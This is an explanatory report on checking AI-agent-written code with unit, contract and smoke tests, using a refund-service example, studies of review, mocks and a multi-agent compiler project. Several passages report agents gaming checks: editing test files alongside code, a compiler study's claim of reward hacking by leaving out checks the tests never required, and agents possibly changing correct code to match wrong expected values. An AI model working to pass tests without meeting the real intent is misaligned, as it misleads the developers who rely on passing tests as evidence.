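# Checking AI-Generated Code with Unit, Contract and Smoke Tests: What Each Layer Can and Cannot Catch

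## Coding agents, tests and the three layers

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs commands and tests, reads the results and edits again. A developer gives the agent a task in ordinary language and gets back a changed program. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes as a software agent that runs on the developer's own machine.

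A software test is a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the one the test's author expected. Programmers wrote tests long before agents existed, mostly to find out whether a change had broken something that used to work. Agents also use test results to revise their code as they work, so they may never have a reason to revisit a mistake that no test exposes.

### The agent's loop

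Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and notes that these phases blend together. In its example, a developer types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the test suite (all the project's tests), reads the error output, searches for, reads and edits the source files involved, and then runs the tests again. If some still fail, the agent starts another round using the new error messages.

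The language model inside the agent only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the commands requested in that text and returns their output. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from August 2026, traces one such step. The model outputs a request to run pytest, a testing tool for Python. The harness checks the request against its permissions and passes it to the operating system. It then adds the result, "2 failed, 14 passed in 3.1s", to the model's input, which the model uses to generate its next step. The loop ends when the model outputs an answer to the user instead of another tool request.

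Ordinarily, the model decides when the work is finished. Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that an agent with no check to run can judge only by whether the work looks done, which leaves the user to notice every mistake. A test suite gives the agent a pass or fail result. Developers can also have Claude Code run a script whenever the agent tries to finish and keep the agent working until the script passes. However, Claude Code lets the agent stop after eight refusals in a row, so a finished session doesn't guarantee that the check passed.

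In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) studied 9,374 recorded runs by 19 agents on the same 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects. On any given bug, the agents that read more code before editing and put more effort into validation tended to succeed more often. In one pair of runs, both agents used the same harness and took about three dozen actions. The agent built on Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked it several times and solved the task. The one built on GPT-4 found the right file, made repeated edits, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

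Those models are old now, and Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that the underlying model was the main driver of both behaviour and success, so careful checking may partly be a sign of a stronger model. The UT Austin slides cite a cleaner comparison. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, kept the model fixed and changed only the harness, and the agent's score on 89 command-line tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5 out of 100. Before the changes, the agent would write a solution, reread its own code and stop. LangChain changed several things at once, but according to the slides, the most helpful was a rule requiring the agent to run its verification instead of looking the code over.

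### More code than people can read

The traditional safeguard is code review, in which a developer submits a pull request (a set of proposed changes) and a colleague reads it before anyone merges it into the shared code. Agents have greatly reduced the work of producing pull requests, but not the work of reading them.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They estimated that adopting an interactive coding agent raised the lines of code a developer wrote by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. They attributed the difference to the stages people still do themselves, including review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports a Harvard paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton that found a much smaller increase in code, 30%, while the average review time rose from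 about 7 days to 10.5. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, but that verification, code review and security now did, according to O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck*.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines records from a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief had asked engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests were AI-authored, and the firm was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI reviewers filled much of the gap, so this is evidence that human review fell behind, but only indirect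 evidence that tests replaced it. Quality didn't visibly collapse, since the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat, although He and colleagues caution that this measure misses many defects.

Agent-written code does not necessarily get less review than code written by people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. But in projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' requests went unreviewed, compared with 35% of the people's. In a 2026 LeadDev survey of 377 software professionals, reported by Inc. Russia, 82% said that staff still checked most or all AI-written code by hand. Only 11% said that reviewers mainly looked at whether the code ran and passed its tests, but 58% said that reviewers understood the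 general idea of the code without following every detail.

People still read agents' code, but often superficially, and usually after the agent has gone through several rounds of testing. Julien Danjou goes further in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*: "The test suite is the first reviewer now." Danjou's company sells software that automates merging, which may explain the enthusiasm, but the order of events is right. Tests are the main check inside the agent's loop, where most of the revising happens, and they can run on every version faster than any reviewer could read it. They are not always an independent check. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found that 81.5% of the agent submissions it examined also edited a test file.

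### A test in four lines

Suppose a shop has a function called `total` that adds up the prices in a customer's basket, in cents. A test for it in Python might look like this:

```python
def test_basket_total():
    prices = FakePrices({"pen": 150, "book": 900})
    result = total(["pen", "book"], prices)
    assert result == 1050
```

The first line names the test. The second is the setup, which prepares whatever the function needs. In the real shop, the prices might come from a service on another machine. Here `FakePrices` replaces that service and always returns 150 for a pen and 900 for a book. Programmers call such a stand-in for a database, service or other dependency a mock. It returns what the test's author expects the real dependency to return. (Some programmers use "mock" for only one kind of stand-in, but here it covers them all.) The third line calls the function on a basket of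 one pen and one book. The fourth is the assertion, which compares the result with 1050 and fails the test if they differ.

The number 1050 is the test's oracle, which is whatever decides whether a result is right. Most tests have this kind of oracle, an expected value that the author worked out beforehand and typed in. The test cannot show that this value is correct.

Suppose `total` mistakenly counts each kind of item only once, however many the customer buys. This mistake is a fault, a term that also covers mistakes in a program's configuration. When the program runs and charges a customer who buys two pens for only one, that wrong behaviour is a failure. A fault can sit in the code for years without causing a failure that anyone sees. The test above won't reveal this fault because its basket holds one pen and one book, so the faulty function still returns the correct total, 1050. When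 a test passes even though the code is wrong, the result is called a false pass. A basket with two pens would have exposed the fault.

The opposite error is a false fail, in which a test rejects correct code. The test's author might add incorrectly and type 1150 as the expected total. Or a programmer might rewrite `total` to fetch all the prices in one request, which works with the real price service but fails the test because the mock can return only one item's price per request.

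False passes and false fails both do more harm when an agent writes the code. After a false pass, the agent has no failing result to act on and may well stop. After a false fail, it may start changing correct code until the result matches a wrong number, whereas a colleague who knew the shop would probably have questioned the number first.

### Three layers

The basket test is designed to check one function in isolation, so it can't show whether the real price service can process the shop's requests or whether the program starts on the machine where customers will use it. Teams therefore combine tests of different scope. In March 2026, Alan Oberto Jimenez, an application architect at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, described one such combination for coding agents in an AWS Architecture Blog post, *Architecting for agentic AI development on AWS*.

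The post holds that when agents write the code, tests "define acceptable behavior" as well as catching changes that break working code. It recommends three layers of tests. Unit tests check one function or class, isolated from networks, databases and cloud services, and run fast enough for an agent to repeat them after every edit. Contract tests check that one service sends and answers messages in the format agreed with another, so that a change to one doesn't silently break the other. Smoke tests briefly check that a deployed system starts and that its main functions respond. The post relies on them to catch configuration and permission problems that appear only when the program runs in the cloud.

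The main argument for this arrangement is speed. According to the post, the sooner an agent sees the effect of a change, the better it can refine it, so as much testing as possible should happen on the local machine, in seconds. For the rest, the agent can deploy a preview environment (a short-lived copy of the whole system), run the smoke tests against it and then remove it. The post also describes a failing test as a kind of documentation, from which the agent should be able to infer the behaviour the test's author wanted.

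These recommendations come from a company that sells cloud services, and several of the tools it suggests are its own. The post includes no measurements, such as how many faults each layer caught on a project or how teams that use all three layers compare with teams that use one. The three kinds of test are much older than coding agents, and this division of labour is a sensible starting point, but the post gives no evidence that the layers leave few gaps between them.

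### A refund service with nine faults

To see the gaps, suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to build a refund service. The service takes an order number, an amount in cents and the requester's identity. It calls a separate payments service, which moves the money, and then records the refund in a database table. It writes to the table under a cloud role, a named set of permissions that the cloud provider attaches to a running program.

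The shop has two rules about money. The refunds on an order may not add up to more than the customer paid. If the refunds on one order total more than $200, a supervisor has to approve them.

The table lists nine faults that the agent's version might contain. Any one of them could occur alone in an otherwise correct service.

| Fault | What is wrong | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | The service refunds more than was paid. | A customer who paid $50 asks for $60 and gets it. |
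| F2 | The service asks for approval at exactly $200. | A refund of $200.00 waits for a supervisor, though the rule covers only totals above that. |
| F3 | The service sends a field named "order" where the payments service expects "order_id". | The payments service doesn't find the order number where it looks for it. |
| F4 | The service sends dollars where cents are meant. | For a $50 refund it sends the number 50, and the customer gets 50 cents. |
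| F5 | The payments service's address is not set in the deployed environment. | The running program doesn't know where to send its request. |
| F6 | The cloud role may not write to the refunds table. | The money goes out, and then the database refuses the record. |
| F7 | Nothing checks that the requester owns the order. | Someone who knows a stranger's order number can set off a refund on it. |
| F8 | The service applies the $200 rule to each request and not to the order's total. | Two refunds of $150 on one order go through without a supervisor. |
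| F9 | The service pays two simultaneous requests. | Two requests for the full price of an $80 order arrive together. Each finds that nothing has gone out yet, and the shop pays $160. |

F1 and F9 are different faults, but both can make the shop pay back more than it received. A single request is enough to cause this with F1, whereas a service with F9 may handle every request correctly as long as requests arrive one at a time.

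## Tests as an executable specification

A specification states what a program has to do. It is executable if a machine can run it against the program and report pass or fail. The AWS post introduces its three layers under the heading "Tests as executable specifications". How well tests serve as a specification depends on how much of the intent they capture, where intent means what the person who asked for the code wanted, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

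### One rule in four forms

The refund service's approval rule began as a written requirement that a supervisor approve the refunds on any order where they total more than $200. The requirement covers every order, but a person has to read it and judge whether the program complies.

A formal specification states the same rule in a notation with an exact meaning: for every order, approval is required if and only if the sum of its refunds, in cents, is greater than 20,000. With the right tools, a programmer can try to prove that the code obeys this rule for every order.

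Documentation describes the system for the people who use or maintain it. If the shop raises the limit to $300 and nobody updates the manual, the manual stays wrong until someone notices.

An executable specification made of tests might look like this, with all amounts in cents:

```python
def test_refund_approval():
    assert needs_approval(already_refunded=0, request=20000) is False
    assert needs_approval(already_refunded=0, request=20001) is True
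```

An agent can run this test after every edit. A service with F2, which asks for approval at exactly $200, fails the first assertion. The test also fails if someone changes the limit without updating it, so it can't go out of date unnoticed, as the manual can. But a service with F8, which applies the $200 limit to each request separately, passes both assertions because both examples start with an order that has no earlier refunds. The two examples therefore allow a fault that the written sentence and the formula both rule out.

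### From test lists to specification by example

In test-driven development, the programmer writes each test before the code it tests. Kent Beck says in *Canon TDD* that he rediscovered the method between 1994, when he wrote the testing tool SUnit for a client, and October 1995, when he demonstrated the method at a conference. The programmer first lists the situations in which the new behaviour should work. She turns one item into a runnable test, changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass, and tidies the code if necessary. She repeats this with the next item until the list is empty.

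A coding agent's loop resembles the middle of this procedure, where the programmer edits and reruns. Much of the thinking happens earlier, in writing the test list, which Beck describes as an analysis of behaviour. The programmer thinks of the basic case, then of what should happen if a service times out or a key is missing from the database, and adds more cases discovered while coding. An agent given a finished test file receives only the result of that analysis, whether it was done well or badly.

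Another common mistake Beck lists is to run the program, copy the value it computed and paste it into the test as the expected value. According to Beck, much of a test's worth comes from double checking, in which the test compares the program's answer with one the test's author worked out separately. If the expected value is copied from the program, the test will pass whether or not the program's answer was right.

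Beck presents this as a workflow for programmers. The idea that tests could also serve as the specification for everyone else owes more to Gojko Adzic, who interviewed successful software teams for his 2011 book *Specification by Example*. The chapter *Key process patterns* (Manning) defines the method as a set of process patterns for making sure a team delivers the right product. The team derives the work from a business goal, writes the specification together, illustrates it with concrete examples and refines it before automating the checks. A later chapter, *Automating validation without changing specifications* (O'Reilly), describes the refined specification as a clear target for programmers and a precise measure of when they have finished.

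For the refund service, a manager and a programmer might have discussed what happens when a customer gets $150 back on Monday and another $150 on Tuesday. That single example would have exposed F8, and writing it as a test would have preserved it.

Some later summaries of the method make stronger claims. LeSS's *Specification by Example*, a guide for organisations with many software teams, uses the formula "tests as requirements, requirements as tests", although it also calls for the team, the product owner and other stakeholders to create those tests in workshops. Martin Fowler is more cautious in an essay reposted on the Chinese blog page *TDD的核心*. He writes that specifications are supposed to be general, whereas examples cover only a few points and leave the reader to infer the rest. He concludes that examples can be the main way to state requirements but not the only one.

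### How little a few examples settle

Some arithmetic supports Fowler's caution. Suppose the shop also has a function that decides whether an order ships free, using five yes/no facts: whether the customer is a member, whether the order is over $50, whether the address is domestic, whether any item is bulky and whether the customer has a coupon. These facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 ways. The function answers yes or no for each combination, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible functions.

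Each test of a new combination fixes the output for that combination, which halves the number of functions that remain. Ten such tests leave 22 combinations untested, so 2²², or about 4.2 million, functions pass all ten. Even 31 tests would leave two functions, which give different outputs for the one untested kind of order.

Bertrand Meyer makes a similar point with a quiz in *A Fundamental Duality of Software Engineering*, on BLOG@CACM. A function yields 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 for the inputs 0 to 5, and the reader has to say what it yields for 6. Most people would probably say 36, the square of 6. Meyer offers another formula, −10 + 5x + |2x − 3| + |2x − 7|, which matches all six values but yields 34 for 6. For an input of 1,000, squaring gives a million and Meyer's formula gives 8,980. He argues that the six values give no reason to prefer one formula over the other.

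Still, a programmer or language model that saw those six values in a test file and wrote a squaring function would nearly always be right, so something besides the tests must be narrowing the choice. Much of that information comes from the prompt, which usually includes a plain-language description of what the function is for. A parameter named `already_refunded` also strongly suggests that earlier refunds count, even though both examples above set it to zero. The surrounding code may show that the rest of the project counts money in cents. Teams can also write down their conventions for the agent, and AWS recommends keeping project rules and a short file on architectural principles in the repository for this purpose.

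The rest comes from the model's sense of what is usual in the large body of existing code it learned from. Better models seem to be better at this. Using *SpecBench*, a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found that stronger and weaker models scored almost equally on the tests they could see, but the stronger ones did better on hidden tests. They attribute the difference partly to a better grasp of the design behind the tests and the written specification.

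Training on typical code helps a model most when the customer wants something typical. If most of the refund code in its training data applies limits to single requests, the model may well fill the gap in the approval test with F8. The shop's rule would then be unusual, and the two examples would not rule out F8.

### What a passing test can show

Edsger Dijkstra (1970), in *Notes on Structured Programming*, gave the best-known statement of this limit: testing can show the presence of bugs, but never their absence. His argument began with a computer his university had bought, which had a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. He asked how anyone could know that the circuit was correct. Trying all 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years.

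The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so its users needed all of them to be right. Testing a sample might miss entire classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that nobody could convincingly establish that the circuit, or a program, was correct without looking inside and reasoning about how it was built.

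There are exceptions. Hillel Wayne's newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a finite set of inputs, a programmer can, in principle, test every one. The shipping function would need 32 tests, which somebody could write in an afternoon. A programmer can also prove that the inputs fall into groups where a function that is right for one member is right for all, and then test one member of each group.

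Proof also has a limit, as Wayne points out. It establishes only that code conforms to a specification, which may be wrong or incomplete. If the shop's formula had used "at least 20,000" instead of "greater than 20,000", a valid proof would have certified F2.

A single failing test is enough to show that a program is wrong, provided the expected value is right. A pass is weaker evidence because it rules out only the programs that get that particular case wrong. When an agent revises its code until every test passes, only this weaker evidence is left.

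### The case for trusting a pass

Developers who merge an agent's work because the tests pass are relying on an argument, though they rarely spell it out. No author cited here asserts the whole of it. The AWS post comes close when it says that tests define acceptable behaviour, but it also recommends automated reviews, protected branches and human involvement in high-impact decisions. Reconstructed in full, the argument has four premises:

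- P1: Everything that matters about the program's behaviour appears in some test.
- P2: Each test's verdict is right.
- P3: The three layers run the code in every condition that matters.
- P4: The verdicts stay reliable when the agent wrote the tests or worked towards them.
- Conclusion: Code that passes all three layers does what the person who asked for it wanted.

If all four premises hold, it's hard to see how the conclusion could fail. If any is false, the code may still be fine, but passing the tests no longer guarantees it.

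Taken literally, P1 would require a test for every input or tests that state general rules, and the shipping function shows how quickly a set of examples falls short of that. Read more loosely, P1 requires at least one good example of every rule, plus an agent that generalises from the examples as their author would. Someone must still have thought of every rule. The shop's two rules are about money, and neither covers who may request a refund. A tester who worked only from those rules would have no reason to write a test that exposes F7, where a stranger can trigger a refund on someone else's order.

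For P2 to hold, the expected values have to be correct. A tester who misreads "more than $200" as "$200 or more" will write a test that accepts F2 and rejects a correct service. Any other test that contradicts the request can likewise accept faulty code and reject correct code. The mocks also have to match the real services. If the mock of the payments service accepts a field named "order", a service with F3 will pass, although the real payments service expects "order_id". The verdict also has to be stable, because if a test passes and later fails on the same code, one of the two results must be wrong.

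P3 concerns the conditions under which the tests run. A test might correctly encode the rule that the shop never refunds more than it received, but check it with only one request at a time. It would satisfy P1 for that rule but miss F9, which occurs only when two requests arrive together. F6 appears only when the service tries to write to the refunds table under its real cloud role. To satisfy P3, a team would have to know which loads, permissions, settings and data matter, and reproduce them.

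P4 requires some independence between the tests and the code. Beck's warning about pasted values applies when one agent writes both, because the agent can carry the same misunderstanding into the function and the expected result. A set of tests can also stop being a good sample of the work once the builder knows exactly which cases will count. Early in his career, Meyer had to evaluate a system that a contractor had built for his company. The contract specified 15 test cases. The program handled all 15 perfectly and did little else, but it met the terms, so the company had to pay. That contractor was human and had a financial motive, so the story isn't evidence about how AI agents behave.

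### A compiler that accepted too much

Early in 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. They worked from scratch and without internet access. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how each agent ran in an endless loop, picking up a new task whenever it finished the last. Carlini did not steer the agents from task to task, and put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of their environment.

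He wrote that the task verifier had to be "nearly perfect", or Claude would solve the wrong problem. So he gathered high-quality compiler test suites, wrote scripts for building open-source software with the new compiler, and designed more tests to catch the mistakes he saw the agents make.

When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as an oracle, so nobody had to write expected values by hand. His test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel didn't work, the fault was in at least one of the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agents could narrow the search from there.

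After two weeks and just under $20,000 in model costs, the agents had produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines. It could build Linux for three processor families and passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite, a set of more than 900 C programs that many compiler developers use.

Zhao and colleagues then ran it on the C compiler tests from their benchmark. It passed 45 of the 46 tests of individual language features (97.8%). It also passed 83.3% of a further 299 tests, failing about 50. Of those 299, 88 combined several features in one program, 150 came from the torture suite, and 61 contained invalid programs that a compiler should reject.

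Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop almost entirely to the invalid programs. They report a pass rate above 97% for the valid programs that combined features. If that rate held for all 238 valid programs, no more than seven of them failed, and the compiler must have wrongly accepted at least 43 of the 61 invalid ones. It accepted a call that passed three numbers to a function taking two, a second definition of the same variable, and an attempt to store the word "hello" in a numeric variable, all of which GCC rejects. A programmer who made one of these mistakes while using Claude's compiler would get no error message, and the program might misbehave later.

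The torture suite could not have revealed this. As Zhao and colleagues describe it, the suite checks that correct programs produce correct output. A compiler must also reject invalid programs, but a suite made up of valid programs does not specify that behavior. If someone deleted every check for invalid code from a good compiler, it would still translate all the valid programs properly, and its score on the suite would not change.

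An agent working towards such a suite even has a slight incentive not to check for invalid code. Adding a check can't make a failing test pass, but a badly written one can refuse a valid program and break a test that used to pass. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because they don't test whether the compiler rejects invalid code. The same is true of the Linux kernel and the other projects that Carlini used, such as the SQLite and Redis databases, which consist of code that existing compilers already accept.

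The compiler handled nearly all of the benchmark's valid programs, even though the agents had never worked on its feature combinations, so Claude must have filled in a great deal that no individual test required. It presumably drew on its knowledge of C. The definition of C also specifies which programs are invalid, but Claude's knowledge had much less effect on how the compiler handled those. One project can't establish a general pattern, but this is what one would expect if agents put their effort into what the tests check.

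The two accounts of the project differ on some points. Zhao and colleagues describe a compiler of 186,000 lines, developed under continuous human supervision and entirely against the torture suite, which they say it passes in full. Carlini reports 100,000 lines, no active human intervention, several test suites and a 99% pass rate. He planned to let Claude keep adding changes after he published, so the benchmark may have used a later and larger version. That would not explain the disagreement about supervision, which weakens one of the lessons Zhao and colleagues draw, that even careful human guidance leaves such a gap. They also count the gap as "reward hacking", meaning that an agent raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure, but an omission from the tests explains the gap just as well.

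GCC has tests for code that a compiler should reject. Its manual page *C Language Testsuites* lists a separate directory for them, `gcc.dg/noncompile`. Zhao and colleagues write that standard compiler suites omit such tests, which is true of the torture suite but not of GCC's tests as a whole. If the agents had also worked against the `noncompile` tests, many of the missing checks would probably have shown up as failures, and the agents would have had a reason to add the checks.

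## Unit tests

The basket test was a unit test because it checked one function without the real price service. NotesByLex's *Unit tests*, a reader's notes on a 2020 book by Vladimir Khorikov, defines a unit test as an automated test that verifies a single unit of behaviour and runs quickly and in isolation from other tests.

A good unit test also gives the same result every time it runs on the same code. A test that depends on today's date or a busy network may pass on one run and fail on another. Such false failures can mislead an agent. James Shore's *Fast, Reliable Tests* warns that when tests often fail at random, programmers start to ignore real failures too.

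### One class or one behaviour

Programmers disagree about what the "unit" is and what the test should isolate it from. The London school tests one class at a time and replaces everything the class depends on with mocks. The classical school isolates the tests from one another, so that they can run in parallel, but lets the code use its real dependencies.

Suppose the refund service has one class that receives requests and another that holds the shop's rules. A London-school programmer tests the request class with a mock of the rules that always returns "allowed". A classical programmer uses the real rules and mocks only the payments service and the database. If the request class swaps the amount paid and the amount requested when it calls the rules, the London-school test still passes, because the mock allows every refund. The classical test fails if it requests $60 on a $50 order and expects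 a refusal. However, a fault in the rules could also make the classical test fail, so the programmer would have to work out which class was at fault.

Jimmy Bogard's *Defining unit tests* (Los Techies, 2011) points out that Beck's original book on test-driven development never tells programmers to test one class at a time or to replace every dependency. Robert C. Martin, on the Clean Coder Blog (2017), criticises a programmer who gave up on unit tests because they kept breaking. The programmer had mocked every collaborator, so every change to a collaborator meant changing the mocks too. The Code Whisperer's *taking a pragmatic view of isolated tests* defends isolation as a design tool because it exposes code that depends too directly on technical details. James Shore's *Testing Without Mocks* proposes keeping the real collaborators and adding an off switch to the code that communicates with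 external systems, though Shore concedes that this has its own drawbacks.

The unit-testing chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* calls the choice of scope "more art than science" but favors real objects over mocks when the real ones are fast and deterministic. It describes an engineer who adds a simple feature in a few dozen lines and gets a screen full of test failures, none of which reveals a bug. The tests relied on the code's internal structure, and she spends the rest of the day or longer repairing them. An AI agent might make the same repairs in minutes, but it would have to decide each time whether the code or the test was wrong, and it could weaken a useful test by mistake.

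### Where unit tests stop

An integration test checks that parts of a system work together, for example that the refund service can write to a real database. Khorikov's definition is broader and counts any automated test that fails his three conditions for a unit test. Because teams use these names so differently, Google sorts its tests by what they may do. Simon Stewart listed the limits on the Google Testing Blog (2010):

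| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No | Same machine only | Yes |
| Database and files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple threads | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit | 60 seconds | 300 seconds | 900 seconds or more |

Stewart equates small tests with unit tests, medium tests with what people often call integration tests, and large tests with tests of the whole system. Software can enforce these rules, for instance by blocking a small test that tries to open a network connection. Small tests also can't use multiple threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), so they are poorly suited to catching F9, where two refund requests arrive together.

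### How many rounds fit in an hour

A 60-second limit is generous for a unit test. *Test Sizes*, part of the documentation for the pytest add-on pytest-test-categories, suggests one second for a small test. *Test suite performance*, from the handbook of the software consultancy Made Tech, sets targets of under 30 seconds for each test suite and under five minutes for all of an application's suites. Neither source reports how long real suites take.

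The length of a test run limits how often an agent can edit and try again. Suppose the agent takes 30 seconds to read the result and write the next edit. An hour then holds 112 complete rounds with a two-second suite and five with a ten-minute suite. Cutting the two-second run to one second would add only four rounds, because reading and editing already take up nearly all the time.

An agent that can run tests more than a hundred times an hour can test each change separately. If it could run them only five times an hour, it would probably have to make several changes before each run, and a failure could then come from any of them. This is why AWS advises teams to keep business rules in a layer of code that doesn't depend on AWS cloud services, so that an agent can test a changed rule without deploying the code.

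### F1, from failure to repair

In a refund service with F1, a customer who paid $50 can ask for $60 and get it. Suppose the decision sits in a function called `may_refund`, which checks only that the request is for a positive amount:

```python
def may_refund(paid, already_refunded, request):
    return request > 0
```

A unit test for the shop's rule, with amounts in cents, could be this short:

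```python
def test_refund_cannot_exceed_payment():
    assert may_refund(paid=5000, already_refunded=0, request=6000) is False
```

The function returns `True`, so the test fails. The central part of pytest's message would look like this:

```
E   assert True is False
E    +  where True = may_refund(paid=5000, already_refunded=0, request=6000)
```

The message includes the function's name, the exact inputs and the wrong answer, and the test's name states the rule. Since the test uses no network or database, the fault must be in `may_refund`, in something it calls, or in the test itself. If a test of the whole deployed system had reported only that a refund went through, the agent would have had many more places to look.

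The agent might now change the last line to `return 0 < request <= paid`. The test passes, and a single $60 request no longer succeeds. But the rule covers all the refunds on an order, and this version would still allow two refunds of $30 on the $50 order. Like the approval test that missed F8, this one includes no earlier refunds. Two more assertions would settle the matter:

```python
    assert may_refund(paid=5000, already_refunded=3000, request=3000) is False
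    assert may_refund(paid=5000, already_refunded=0, request=5000) is True
```

A correct repair is `return request > 0 and already_refunded + request <= paid`. Only the last assertion checks that a valid refund is allowed, so without it, a function that refused every refund would pass.

After the repair, the agent reruns the whole suite to see whether the change has broken anything else. Such a break is a regression, a fault in something that used to work, and unit tests are good at catching regressions in pure logic, meaning code whose result depends only on its inputs. They are also good at catching wrong calculations, such as a basket that charges for one pen when the customer buys two, and mishandled inputs, such as a negative refund or an empty order number. In each case a few chosen values are enough to produce the failure, although somebody still has to choose them. (Values at the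 edge of a rule, as in F2, are easy to leave out.)

Other faults appear only under conditions that a small test can't create. Google's *Larger Testing* gives the example of faults under load, which may take thousands or millions of requests per second to reproduce.

### Testing against a belief

To test more than pure logic in isolation, the programmer needs mocks. This test checks that the refund service sends a refund to the payments service and records it in the table:

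```python
def test_refund_is_sent_and_recorded():
    payments, table = Mock(), Mock()
    send_refund("A17", 5000, payments, table)
    payments.post.assert_called_once_with({"order": "A17", "amount": 5000})
    table.write.assert_called_once()
```

`Mock()`, from Python's standard library, creates an object that accepts any call and records it. The last two lines check which calls it received. A service with F3 passes this test because the test's author also believed that "order" was the right field name. The test never calls the real payments service, so it checks the code only against the author's belief about that service.

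A service with F6 also passes the unit tests. Its cloud role does not have permission to write to the refunds table, but the mock table has no roles and accepts every write.

A test author who knew the right field name would have written a test that exposed F3. Better information would not help in the same way with F6. The author could program the mock table to refuse the write, which would show how the service handles a refusal, but no mock can show whether the real database will refuse, because that depends on permissions set in the cloud.

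A test that uses a mock can also give the wrong result when the author's beliefs are correct. Google gives the example of a test that creates a user and checks that the code called the database's `put` function. The test still passes if a bug then deletes the record, and it fails if a programmer switches to a different call that stores an equivalent record. Google recommends retrieving the user from the system afterwards, which avoids both errors.

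Mocks remain popular because they respond immediately, give the same answer every time, and can produce on demand errors that a real service might produce once a month. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a payment function that should try up to three times if the bank's service times out. The mock bank times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. A correct function stops there, but a faulty one ignores the approval and calls the bank a third time. Both report success, so checking only the final result would miss the fault. Because the mock counts calls, the test can catch it by asserting that there were exactly two.

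It would be hard to make a real bank time out on request. Ning and colleagues cite earlier research in which 83% of the tests that used mocks did so because the real dependency was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable. Without mocks, many of these tests may be impractical.

### How often agents use mocks

In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined about 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025. These came from 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories that contained configuration files for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot or Cursor. They identified agents' commits by author and co-author names, and counted a commit as adding mocks if it gave a test file a new name that contained a word such as "mock", "stub" or "fake".

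Agents touched test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for other committers. Among the commits that touched tests, 36% of those by agents added mocks (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% of those by others (40,966 of 158,326).

Part of that gap may reflect the kinds of project agents mostly work in. The difference shrank when Hora and Robbes compared agents with other committers inside the same repositories. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the typical share was 36% for agents and 28% for other committers, which Hora and Robbes class as a small effect. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, and the effect was negligible. The comparison group may also include some AI-written code, since a developer can commit an agent's work without crediting it.

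Hora and Robbes counted mocks without measuring the harm they did, so a commit that mocks a bank to test a timeout counts the same as one that needlessly mocks a simple calculation. They left it to future work to find out which mocks were avoidable and whether they made the tests worse.

Hora and Robbes advise putting guidance on mocks into the instruction files that agents read. In October 2025, GitHub had about 112,000 such files for Claude Code, and about 13,000 of them mentioned mocks. The instructions for browser-use, a project for automating web browsers, included the rule "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for language models. Hora and Robbes found only five agent commits that added mocks to that project, two of which didn't seem to fall under the exception.

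### How well models and agents write them

Ning and colleagues studied the quality of AI-written mocks. They collected 165 test suites for real projects, 59 in Java and 106 in Python, and removed the mocks, their programmed responses, and the assertions about how the code should call them. They then asked six language models and three coding agents to write the missing parts. All three agents used the same model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the researchers could also compare it with and without an agent's tools.

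The tools greatly affected whether the tests ran and passed. On Java, DeepSeek alone got 44% of the tests to pass, and the three agents got between 71% and 89%. On Python, DeepSeek alone got 87%, and the agents got between 79% and 96%.

Ning and colleagues checked the quality of the passing tests by planting faults in how the code called its dependencies, such as dropping a call, repeating it or changing its arguments. They kept only faults that the original suites detected through their assertions about mocks. On Python, the suites by DeepSeek alone caught 97.5% of these faults, while the agents' suites caught between 70% and 90%. On Java, DeepSeek alone caught 69% and the agents between 60% and 71%. The Java comparison is hard to interpret because it covers only passing suites, and the agents produced many more of these, perhaps including harder ones. The pass rates were closer on Python,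 so this is less likely to explain the agents' lower scores there.

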